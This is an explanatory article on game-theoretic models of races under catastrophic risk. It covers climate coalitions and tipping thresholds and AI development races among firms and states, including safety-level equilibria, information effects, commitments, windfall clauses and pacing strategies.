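Caution also depends on what users expect of one another. As in the pool game, pessimism can be self-fulfilling, so draining the reservoir immediately is always an equilibrium too. But caution does not require much trust. In the case where 70 percent is safe, a user who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all nine others will grab as much as they can still gets 0.79 on average by staying put, compared with 0.46 by joining the grab.

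Expectations become more fragile if the amount available to take grows over time. Diekert observes that users have a strong incentive to act first if they see the temptation growing and doubt that the others will resist it.

Diekert and Barrett reach different conclusions mostly because their players start from different positions. In both models, a player compares what it gains from one more unit with the added chance of disaster multiplied by the loss. Diekert's users are already within a safe range and only have to refrain from taking more, and they stand to lose the reservoir's entire future value. Barrett's countries must pay to reach safety, but his model also has a safe equilibrium under uncertainty if the loss is large enough relative to the range of uncertainty.

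The climate looks more like Barrett's case. Carbon dioxide has already passed the lower end of the estimated threshold range for the ice sheets. Barrett also cites estimates that the Greenland ice sheet would take from 300 to more than 1,000 years to disappear, so its survival so far does not prove that today's level is safe. Diekert's cautious equilibrium is more plausible where damage appears quickly and users have enough safe use to lose.

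### What countries outside a coalition do

In Barrett's model without a catastrophe, countries outside a treaty do not change their own plans when members cut emissions further, because each unit cut brings them the same benefit whatever the total. But few countries join. With 20 countries and b and c equal to 1, a stable treaty has three members, which cut 3 units each, while the others cut 1 each. This raises the total cut from 20 units to 26. The best total for all 20 countries together would be 400.

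Outsiders do respond to members' emission cuts when each further degree of warming does more harm than the last. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) models twelve world regions that can join or leave a coalition as temperatures rise. An outsider emits until the benefit of one more unit equals the future damage that unit will do to it, and that damage is smaller in a cooler world. So when a fixed group of members cuts emissions and slows warming, outsiders emit more than they otherwise would. This offsets part of the members' effort, much as rivals in the pool game take some of what a restrained player leaves.

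Even with this response, the coalition that holds together in the simulations leads to less warming and higher total payoffs than no cooperation. But a coalition of only the advanced economies leaves emissions and temperatures close to what they would be with no coalition, while one of only emerging and developing regions comes close to the result of including everyone.

A larger problem in this model is that members leave. As the world warms, the gap widens between what a region would emit outside the coalition and what it may emit inside, and leaving becomes more tempting. Cai and colleagues set the hazard rate of a tipping event at zero up to 2°C of warming and let it rise from there. If every region belonged to the coalition and none could leave, the new danger would make them cut emissions at once. When regions are free to leave, India does so as warming reaches 2°C, around 2046, and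 a group of other Asian countries follows after a tipping event that the simulation places in 2060. Regions that leave emit more, and on balance the threat of tipping raises total emissions, which shrinks the countries' joint buffer. This result comes from numerical simulations with particular assumptions, including that tipping doubles the damage from warming, and does not follow from the theory alone.

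Cai and colleagues find that benefits reserved for members, such as shared technology and lower tariffs, sustain coalitions of about the same size as penalties on outsiders do. The penalties reduce emissions more, but the benefits leave the regions better off in total.

Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If such restrictions cost a country more than it gains by staying out, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to join. The penalty then gives countries the same reason to cooperate that a known threshold would have given them, even if nobody can tell where the danger begins.

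## The 2013 model of teams racing to build the first AI

Armstrong and colleagues described a race in which only the winner's precautions affect the danger, unlike the pool game and the climate models, where everyone's use adds to it. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released their model as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

### The rules of the race

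Each of n teams has a capability c, which determines how quickly it could build an AI if it took no precautions. Each capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its safety buffer in this model. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

Full safety therefore sets a team back by one unit of capability. If μ is large, teams' capabilities usually differ by more than that, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. The least careful team almost always wins when μ is close to zero.

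The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e is *enmity*, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. On average, the winner gets s and each loser gets (1 − e)s.

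### Why a closer rival means less safety

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat and get (1 − e)s on average. To win instead, it must make up for its lower capability by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its average payoff. Overtaking is better for the runner-up if

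s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win. This level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. If its lead is at least as large as e, it can choose full safety. With enmity at 0.6, for example, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.5.

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 1 | 0% |
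| 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

When two teams are equally capable, disaster is certain. If both chose the same positive level of safety, each would have an even chance of winning, and either could guarantee a win by lowering its safety very slightly. This remains true until both reach zero. Then, as in the overdrawn pool, neither can improve matters alone, because a team that adds precautions loses to a rival that has none.

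### What the runner-up must do

The teams choose at the same time, so the leader cannot wait to see whether its rival will overtake. Δ/e can be part of a Nash equilibrium only if the runner-up's choice is low enough to stop the leader from adding more safety. This requires equal scores, so the runner-up must choose Δ/e − Δ, or (1 − e)Δ/e, and the leader must win ties.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the runner-up chooses 0.2, and neither can gain by changing its choice alone. If the leader raised its safety to 0.51, it would lose to a team with safety of 0.2, and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.08. The runner-up's payoff from losing is 0.2, and it would get slightly less if it cut its safety further and won.

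In another equilibrium, the runner-up chooses no safety at all, since a team that expects to lose gives up nothing by doing so. The leader could then choose a safety level of at most 0.3 and still win, so the risk would be 70 percent instead of 50. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a reason to prefer the safer equilibrium. It adds luck to the race, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. A runner-up that might win by luck has a reason to keep some precautions. With luck in the model there is only one equilibrium, and as the luck shrinks to nothing, that equilibrium approaches the one in which the leader chooses Δ/e.

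### Teams that know less

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less, including a case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team can know its staff and budget but not its capability, because it may not know how hard AI is to build or which approach will work.

Suppose all the teams choose the same safety s, and one of them trims its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. Against this, if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, its chance of success is now lower by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

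s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

In the other case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. With two teams, a team that cuts its safety by ε loses ε · x/μ on average, because x/μ is its chance of winning. Each team balances this loss against the better chance of winning by choosing a safety level of x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. With n teams, the divisor is 1 + (n − 1)e. Weak teams therefore take more risk than capable ones, since they seldom win and so lose little by cutting safety.

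Suppose there are two teams, with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose a safety level of μ/(en) = 1, and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the risk is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to 1, and the risk averaged over all possible leads is 42 percent.

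The same calculation for other values gives the following risks for two teams.

| Enmity | Highest capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows itself | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The private-information figures for μ = 1 come from the integral in the 2013 report. The simplified formula printed beside it contains an error and gives higher risks at low μ.

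### Why knowledge raises the risk

A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are has to assume that it is as likely to win as anyone else, so it has a lot to lose by cutting its precautions. Once it learns that it is weak, it has less to lose and cuts them. Slightly stronger teams then also have to cut theirs to stay ahead.

Knowing the rival's capability adds a different danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes great risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take great risks if their capabilities are close. In the example with capabilities up to 2, the risk under private information exceeds 50 percent only if both teams are below 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Under public information, it exceeds 50 percent whenever the teams are within 0.5 of each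 other, which happens 44 percent of the time. The difference grows with μ, because the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

The race can also be safer when teams know each other's capabilities. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own. With public capabilities, a lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety, but a team that knows only its own capability would need one of 1.5, which no team has.

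Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when both capability and enmity matter little, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for any agreement.

The advice also depends on how reliably the highest score wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, m. When m is 6, a team whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. In their simulation with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6. Below that, close rivals gain too little from cutting corners to justify the danger. Whatever m is, teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

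Luck also makes a tie less dangerous. Their payoffs imply that two evenly matched teams choose a safety of 2/(em), up to 1. With enmity e of 1 and m of 6, that is one third instead of zero. The certain disaster in the 2013 model therefore depends on the assumption that the tiniest advantage decides the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was behind and rapidly built up its own forces. In 1961, it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the idea that a country which thinks itself weak takes more risks. But the main danger in that race was that larger arsenals might lead to war, whereas the model concerns accidents caused by careless development.

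Their example of the atomic bomb is closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb. The United States greatly increased its spending, and later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to greater decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so greater enmity could explain the change equally well.

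### A leader that promises more safety

In equilibrium, the leader chooses as much safety as it can without being overtaken. The 2013 report does not cover a leader that publicly commits to more safety than that, but the model's payoffs are enough to work out the consequences.

Suppose the leader commits to a safety level S above Δ/e before the runner-up chooses. The runner-up now does better by overtaking. It has no reason to be more reckless than it must, so it chooses a level just below S − Δ and wins. The risk of disaster is then 1 − (S − Δ), compared with 1 − Δ/e in equilibrium. The leader's unilateral buffer therefore raises the total risk if

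S < Δ(1 + 1/e),

and lowers it if S is above that level.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the dividing line is 0.8.

| Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equilibrium) | leader | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | runner-up | 0.3 | 70% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | runner-up | 0.5 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
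| 0.9 | runner-up | 0.6 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 1 | runner-up | 0.7 | 30% | 0.28 | 0.70 |

A leader that raises its safety above 0.5 does the most harm when it goes only slightly over. It then loses the race to a team with a safety of about 0.2, and the risk jumps from 50 to 80 percent. If the leader takes more precautions, the runner-up can take more too and still win, so a very careful leader can make the race safer even though it loses.

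Whether such a commitment can help at all depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is 0.5 and enmity is still 0.6, the leader can choose a safety of 0.83 in equilibrium, for a risk of 17 percent. Committing to full safety would let the runner-up win with a safety of 0.5, and the risk would rise to 50 percent. At this level of enmity, no commitment above Δ/e lowers the risk once the lead exceeds 0.375. (A lead of 0.6 or more gives full safety anyway.)

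If the lead is small, the leader may even gain from giving it up. With a lead of 0.1, the risk of disaster in equilibrium is 83 percent and the leader gets 0.17 on average. If the leader commits to full safety instead, the runner-up wins with a safety of 0.9, the risk falls to 10 percent and the leader gets 0.36 on average. At this level of enmity, the leader gains from giving up any lead below about 0.19. If enmity were 1, it would never gain, because it would get nothing from the rival's success.

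All of this requires the runner-up to know about the commitment and believe it. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the leader secretly raises its safety to 0.9, while the runner-up keeps its safety at the equilibrium level of 0.2. The runner-up then wins unexpectedly, and the risk is 80 percent instead of 40.

### Agreements that bind both teams

A rule that binds both teams reduces risk much more than a promise by the leader alone. Suppose the lead is 0.3, and a rule prohibits either team from choosing a safety level below 0.7. The runner-up could overtake a leader that has chosen full safety only by going below 0.7, which the rule forbids. The leader therefore chooses full safety and still wins, and the risk falls from 50 percent to zero. The leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.4. If the leader alone promises a much stricter safety level of 0.9, the risk is still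 40 percent.

Lower enmity between teams also allows more safety, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model with an agreement under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Because the winner keeps less of the profit, the loser minds losing less.

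For example, suppose the winner must donate half of its prize, and each team values a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar of its own. With enmity of 0.6, each team values a dollar its rival keeps at 40 percent of its own. If the AI succeeds, the prize is now worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser. The loser gets 0.3 less than the winner's 0.8, so effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.375. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.4.

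Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from such an agreement in a wide range of cases, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. They propose that it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm has to go first. A more serious obstacle is that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, at the start. A company that sees alarming results late in development cannot add precautions, and its rivals cannot reward it for doing so. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that questions about observing rivals and coordinating over time do not arise in such a race. This matters for the finding about information, because in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to one another's progress, they find that hidden capabilities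 make restraint harder to sustain.

The model also gives every team the same enmity. Letting enmity differ between teams changes little in the public case, because the derivation of Δ/e uses only the runner-up's enmity. How much the leader would mind losing does not affect its safety. A leader can therefore take more precautions if it convinces its closest rival that it has little to fear from the leader's victory.

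In some later models, the harm from a disaster can exceed the value of winning. One such model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), has two states that can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. In some cases, unlike in the 2013 equilibrium, the state that is ahead pauses while the other races, because the leader is likely to win anyway and the laggard sees a small chance of catching up.

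The 2013 model can already account for a worse disaster. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a disaster −C. Rescaling these payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a victory 1 gives the 2013 model with an enmity of W/(1 + C). Greater fear of disaster therefore has the same effect as less fear of losing. If C rises from 0 to 1, enmity halves and a leader in a close race can be twice as safe.

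A more basic doubt is whether every precaution is a handicap, as the score c − s assumes. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a similar race. In a response included in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the book, Miles Brundage says the model is probably too simple to fit reality well and is most useful for examining assumptions. Customers may prefer careful companies, for instance, and AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. To the extent that precautions help a team win, it has no reason to cut them when a rival comes close.

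Finally, the model assumes that nothing can go wrong during development and that a losing team's experiments threaten nobody. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by letting the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety, so a careful team makes the outcome somewhat safer even if it loses. But each team also bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the risk rises regardless of what the teams know about one another. For two teams that know nothing, with enmity of 1, capabilities up to 1 and no luck, weighting both teams' precautions equally cuts the safety each team chooses from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent.

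## How the number of competitors changes safety

In the 2013 model, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' choose less safety as the number of teams grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the total speed and the risk that AGI ends in disaster once it arrives.

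### Speed or safety

A simplified race reproduces the main results. Its formulas illustrate the argument and are not the paper's own.

Suppose that each of n firms has resources R, and that firm i spends a share xᵢ on speed and the rest on safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of R · xᵢ per year. If it gets there first, the risk of disaster is also xᵢ, so a firm that spent everything on speed would be certain to cause one. The winner gets 1 if its AGI is safe, and the other firms get 0. A disaster costs every firm 1. If firms discount the future at a yearly rate r, firm i's expected payoff is

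Uᵢ = R · (xᵢ(1 − 2xᵢ) − S) / (r + R · X),

where S is the sum of its rivals' squared shares and X is the sum of all firms' shares. An AGI that firm i builds is worth 1 − 2xᵢ to it on average, while one that rival j builds is worth −xⱼ. The denominator reduces gains and losses that lie further in the future.

The payoff is highest when

1 − 4xᵢ = Uᵢ, or equivalently xᵢ = (1 − Uᵢ)/4.

Extra speed makes a firm more likely to win but also makes its AGI more dangerous, and the left side of the condition combines these effects. The right side is what the firm can expect if the race continues, which it gives up when its own AGI arrives. A firm with good prospects therefore spends less on speed.

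Splitting the pool makes each firm less likely to win, but each still suffers the full harm of a disaster. Every firm's prospects are therefore worse, so it has less to lose by hurrying. In the table, firms discount the future by 5 percent a year, and the whole pool would bring AGI within a year on average if all of it went into speed.

| Firms | Risk of disaster | Average wait for AGI | Each firm's expected payoff | Risk if resources double |
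|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 8.6 years | 0.54 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 4.7 years | 0.15 | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 3.7 years | −0.07 | 27.0% |
| 10 | 29.9% | 3.3 years | −0.20 | 30.4% |

### The critical market size

With more than three firms in this example, each expects to lose from the race and would be better off if nobody built AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the point where this happens the critical market size. It depends on how bad a disaster is. If each firm lost half as much in a disaster, the critical size here would be four.

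Firms keep racing above this size because stopping alone makes them worse off. Suppose one of the four firms in the table leaves and takes its resources with it. The other three face less competition, and the risk falls from 26.8 to 25 percent. But the firm that left has no chance of the prize, and its expected loss grows from 0.07 to 0.20. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three economists work, Dziuda likewise explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

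A firm may even build an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off, because it expects a rival's AGI to be worse still. If the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent whoever builds the AGI, the firm values its own at −0.2 and a rival's at −0.6. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar incentive in a two-player race in which both players suffer the catastrophe, whichever of them causes it.

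The critical market size also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical size, firms expect to gain from AGI, so its earlier arrival gives them more to protect. They then spend a smaller share on speed, which lowers the risk. Above the critical size, extra resources bring an expected loss closer, and firms spend a larger share on speed. In the table, doubling resources has a small effect except when there is only one firm, but the effect reverses direction at three firms.

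### Mergers, limits and promises

Merging ten firms into two, without reducing their total resources, lowers the risk in the example from 29.9 to 21.4 percent. Limits on resources such as computing power have a less predictable effect. Halving the resources of ten firms lowers the risk slightly, to 29.1 percent, but halving those of two firms raises it from 21.4 to 22.1 percent. Halving the two firms' resources also roughly doubles the average wait, to nine years, so it could still be worthwhile if others used the time to make AI safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

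A firm may also gain by publicly committing to more safety. Suppose one firm in the two-firm race commits to spending 17 percent on speed instead of 21.4 percent. Its rival's prospects improve, and the rival cuts its own share to 20.2 percent. The risk falls to 18.7 percent. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 0.146 to 0.152, and its rival's rises to 0.194.

In the 2013 model, by contrast, such a promise can raise the risk, because a runner-up that gets just ahead is sure to win. Here a small speed advantage only makes winning a little more likely, so the rival has reason to protect its improved prospects rather than rush to overtake.

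The firm that makes the promise gains very little, while its rival gains much more. A rule limiting both firms' spending on speed to 10 percent would lower the risk to 10 percent and give each firm a payoff of 0.23. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation for this reason, which would help explain why some AI executives call for stricter rules while investing billions in development.

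### A careful developer in the race

The economists also see merit in a publicly funded developer that puts safety ahead of speed. It could reach AGI more safely and, according to the Harris School article, encourage private firms to be more careful. The same reasoning applies to a private company that stays in the race because it believes it is more careful than its rivals.

Suppose a third developer joins the two firms in the example, with the same resources as each of them, and commits to a fixed level of risk.

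| Third developer's risk | Risk if another firm wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No third developer | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 22.6% | 20.3% |
| 15% | 23.3% | 21.3% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 22.9% |

The newcomer makes the other two less likely to win, so they spend more on speed. Its participation lowers the overall risk only if its own risk is below about 15 percent. A newcomer with a 20 percent risk makes the race more dangerous, even though it is somewhat more careful than the others. Even a newcomer with a 10 percent risk shortens the average wait for AGI from 4.7 to 3.6 years.

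A newcomer makes the other firms more careful only if its risk is smaller than the loss they already expect, which is possible only above the critical market size. Suppose a public developer with a 10 percent risk joins the ten firms in the first table, each of which expects to lose 0.20. If it has half their combined resources, the private firms' risk falls from 29.9 to 29.5 percent. The overall risk falls further, to 26.7 percent, mainly because the public developer wins about one race in seven.

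These calculations assume that the careful developer keeps its risk low. If it relaxed its precautions under competitive pressure, it would count as an ordinary competitor. If all three developers in the first example were ordinary firms, the risk would be 25 percent.

### When more rivals mean more care

Adding competitors does not make every race more dangerous. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied a contest in which players choose how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any player passes an unknown danger threshold, so the least careful player determines the risk for everyone.

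If F is the chance of catastrophe at that player's level, and w is player i's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, player i's expected payoff is

(1 − F) · w · π − F,

where π is the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe. A player who is more careful than the others can loosen its restrictions without adding to the danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. The player who most wants to win determines which levels can last, because it has the strongest reason to go further.

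A single developer has nobody to beat and so no reason to take any risk. The contest is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer as more join, provided that no player values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. For players at the same level, the extra chance of winning from slightly looser restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This fraction is 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten. The danger from looser restrictions does not shrink this way, because a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it harms.

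The number of firms has the opposite effect in the simplified AGI race because a firm's carelessness matters only if that firm wins. With ten firms instead of two, extra speed adds only about a third as much to a firm's chance of winning, but the added danger matters only a fifth as often. Hurrying therefore becomes more attractive relative to the danger it adds.

Polborn gives an example in which winning is worth a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and a player that is 1 percent less restrained than a single rival wins 57 percent of the time. With two players, the risk of catastrophe is 42 percent. For ten players, Polborn's formula gives 21 percent, but it only ensures that no player can gain by becoming slightly more reckless. At that level, a player could still gain by going 10 percent further at once. The lowest risk at which no player can gain from a larger step either is about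 34 percent, so adding competitors still lowers the risk, though by less than the formula implies.

This contest also always has an equilibrium in which every player is fully reckless. If only one player holds back, that player becomes less likely to win and nobody becomes safer, much as in the overdrawn pool.

### Waiting for a rival to test the danger

A rival's advance can also provide information. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Each system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns a total of 1 per period, while the owner of an unsafe one must pay damages of L. Everyone then learns that the system is unsafe, and the owner can withdraw it. When both firms are in the market, they split the profits and damages.

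Releasing now brings an average first-period payoff of

E = (1 − λ) − λL.

The interesting case is when E is negative, so that a release now would lose money unless it brought some later advantage. A firm that releases first and turns out to be safe keeps a share k of the market, more than half, if its rival enters later. The expected gain from getting ahead is therefore

G = δ · (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) · (k − ½),

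where δ is the weight on the second period and ρ measures how closely the two systems' safety is related, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if both are safe or both unsafe. The expression (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the chance that both are safe.

If private tests always detect an unsafe system, what the firms do depends on how G compares with |E|, the loss from releasing alone.

| Gain from getting ahead | Result |
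|---|---|
| G greater than \|E\| | Both release now |
| G between \|E\|/2 and \|E\| | Either both release now or both wait |
| G less than \|E\|/2 | Both wait |

The middle case arises because a firm that releases alongside its rival bears only half the loss. Each firm may therefore release because it expects the other to, even though both would do better if both waited.

Suppose λ is 0.3, L is 3, both periods count equally, and the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Then |E| is 0.2. If the first firm to release keeps 90 percent of the market, G is 0.28 and both firms rush. Each expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.35 if both had waited. If the first firm keeps only 60 percent, G is 0.07 and both wait.

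When tests are less reliable, a firm can learn something from a rival's release that it cannot find out for itself. Suppose the first firm to release still keeps 60 percent of the market, but private tests detect an unsafe system only 60 percent of the time. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Firm waits | 0.28 | 0.06 |

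If the rival releases its system, the firm does better by waiting, because it will learn for certain whether its own system is safe. If the rival waits, the firm does better by releasing. One firm therefore releases first and the other waits, and the one that waits expects to earn more.

For systems that are either both safe or both unsafe, the general conditions are similar to those for perfect tests. A firm waits for its rival's results if G is less than |E|/2. If its rival waits, it releases its own system only if

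G + δλL(1 − β²)/2 > |E|,

where β is the probability that a test detects an unsafe system. The added term is the loss the firm expects from undetected danger if both wait. If tests detect 90 percent of unsafe systems, both firms in the example wait.

A fast-moving rival can therefore make a firm more cautious, which does not happen in most of the race models. But this depends on the assumptions that a dangerous system can be withdrawn and that a rival's disaster does not harm the waiting firm. If the first unsafe release harmed everyone irreversibly, as in the AGI race, waiting would give a firm no chance to act on what it learned.

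Firms may release their systems too early for society's good even when a disaster is reversible, because the damages they pay may cover only part of the harm. Choi and colleagues calculate the damages that would lead a single firm to release at the best time for society. With two competing firms, the same damages would align only their joint interests with society's, so both could still rush if releasing first brought a large enough advantage.

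## Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In most of the AI races described so far, each firm chooses its precautions once and cannot react when a rival changes pace. Fudenberg and Koh drop this restriction in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a response to AI executives' public calls in 2026 to slow frontier development. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would restrain each other without government intervention.

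### Capability, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total distance it has covered. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If both firms go at full speed, each firm's capability therefore grows faster than the threshold by 1 − g.

There is no danger while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate depends on the distance D between the two and never falls as D grows. In one simple case, the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. In another, it equals κD for some constant κ.

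A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Each firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, profits grow even when both firms advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r, high enough to keep the total value of a race finite.

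Firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until it rises to their level. With the numbers used below, two firms that stop 0.2 units above the threshold must wait 0.4 units of time for it to reach them, and they face a 23 percent chance of disaster during that wait.

### Racing, pacing and the effective hazard

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing plan, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing plan, in which its speed depends on where the firms are. Under the pacing plan, if the firms are level and below the threshold, both go at full speed until they reach it and then advance at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous. In the example below, the switch to racing happens about 0.65 above the threshold.

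A firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up. This raises its profits and adds no danger, since the danger depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced. The leader has to decide whether to slow down and let the other firm catch up.

Firms that pace know where the threshold is and control their speed perfectly, so they leave no safety buffer, whatever their rival's pace. The rival's pace does affect whether a firm stops at the threshold or crosses it.

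The choice between the plans depends on how dangerous a race would be, but the hazard in a race can rise as the firms get further ahead. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard rate that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much to a firm as the actual race. If R is the value of racing forever from a tie at the threshold, per unit of the firm's current profit, the effective hazard is

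1/R − (r − α + β).

Pacing forever from the same position is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).

### Three regions

The paper looks for equilibria in which each firm's plan depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and is a best response in every situation that could arise, including those in which one firm is ahead. The effective hazard determines which plans are best responses.

| Effective hazard | Racing plan | Pacing plan |
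|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| above (1 − g)α | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from what a firm can earn by abandoning pacing. Suppose both firms are pacing at the threshold, and one starts to race and never stops. Its rival cannot go faster, so the racing firm always sets the frontier. It faces the same danger as if both firms were racing and earns at least as much at every moment. Its payoff is therefore at least the value of racing, however the rival responds.

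Racing makes profits grow at α − β instead of g(α − β), but it exposes the firms to the hazard. If the effective hazard is smaller than the extra growth, (1 − g)(α − β), nothing can keep the firms at the threshold.

The upper cutoff comes from the case where one firm stops racing. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and its rival always races. If the leader paces for a short time, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profits and avoids the hazard while it stays in front. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profits by the same amount either way, so β does not affect the comparison. When the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains by pacing for a while, even though its rival never does.

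Only a leader has this option. Once the rival has caught up, it sets the frontier itself, so a firm that slows down gives up profits without making anyone safer.

Between the cutoffs, a firm benefits from holding back if and only if doing so leads its rival to hold back too. The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, which measures what a firm gains from its rival's restraint. If a rival's progress did not harm a firm, this middle region would disappear.

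### The same slowdown with two outcomes

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, with κ ≈ 6.4. If the firms race from the threshold, the hazard reaches 0.3 after 0.1 units of time and 1.6 after 0.5. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. Racing forever is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, and pacing forever is worth 0.4, so both firms would prefer to pace.

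The leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader slows to match the rising safety threshold while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profits stay constant because its own progress adds as much to them as the follower's progress takes away. The discounted value of those profits is 0.150.

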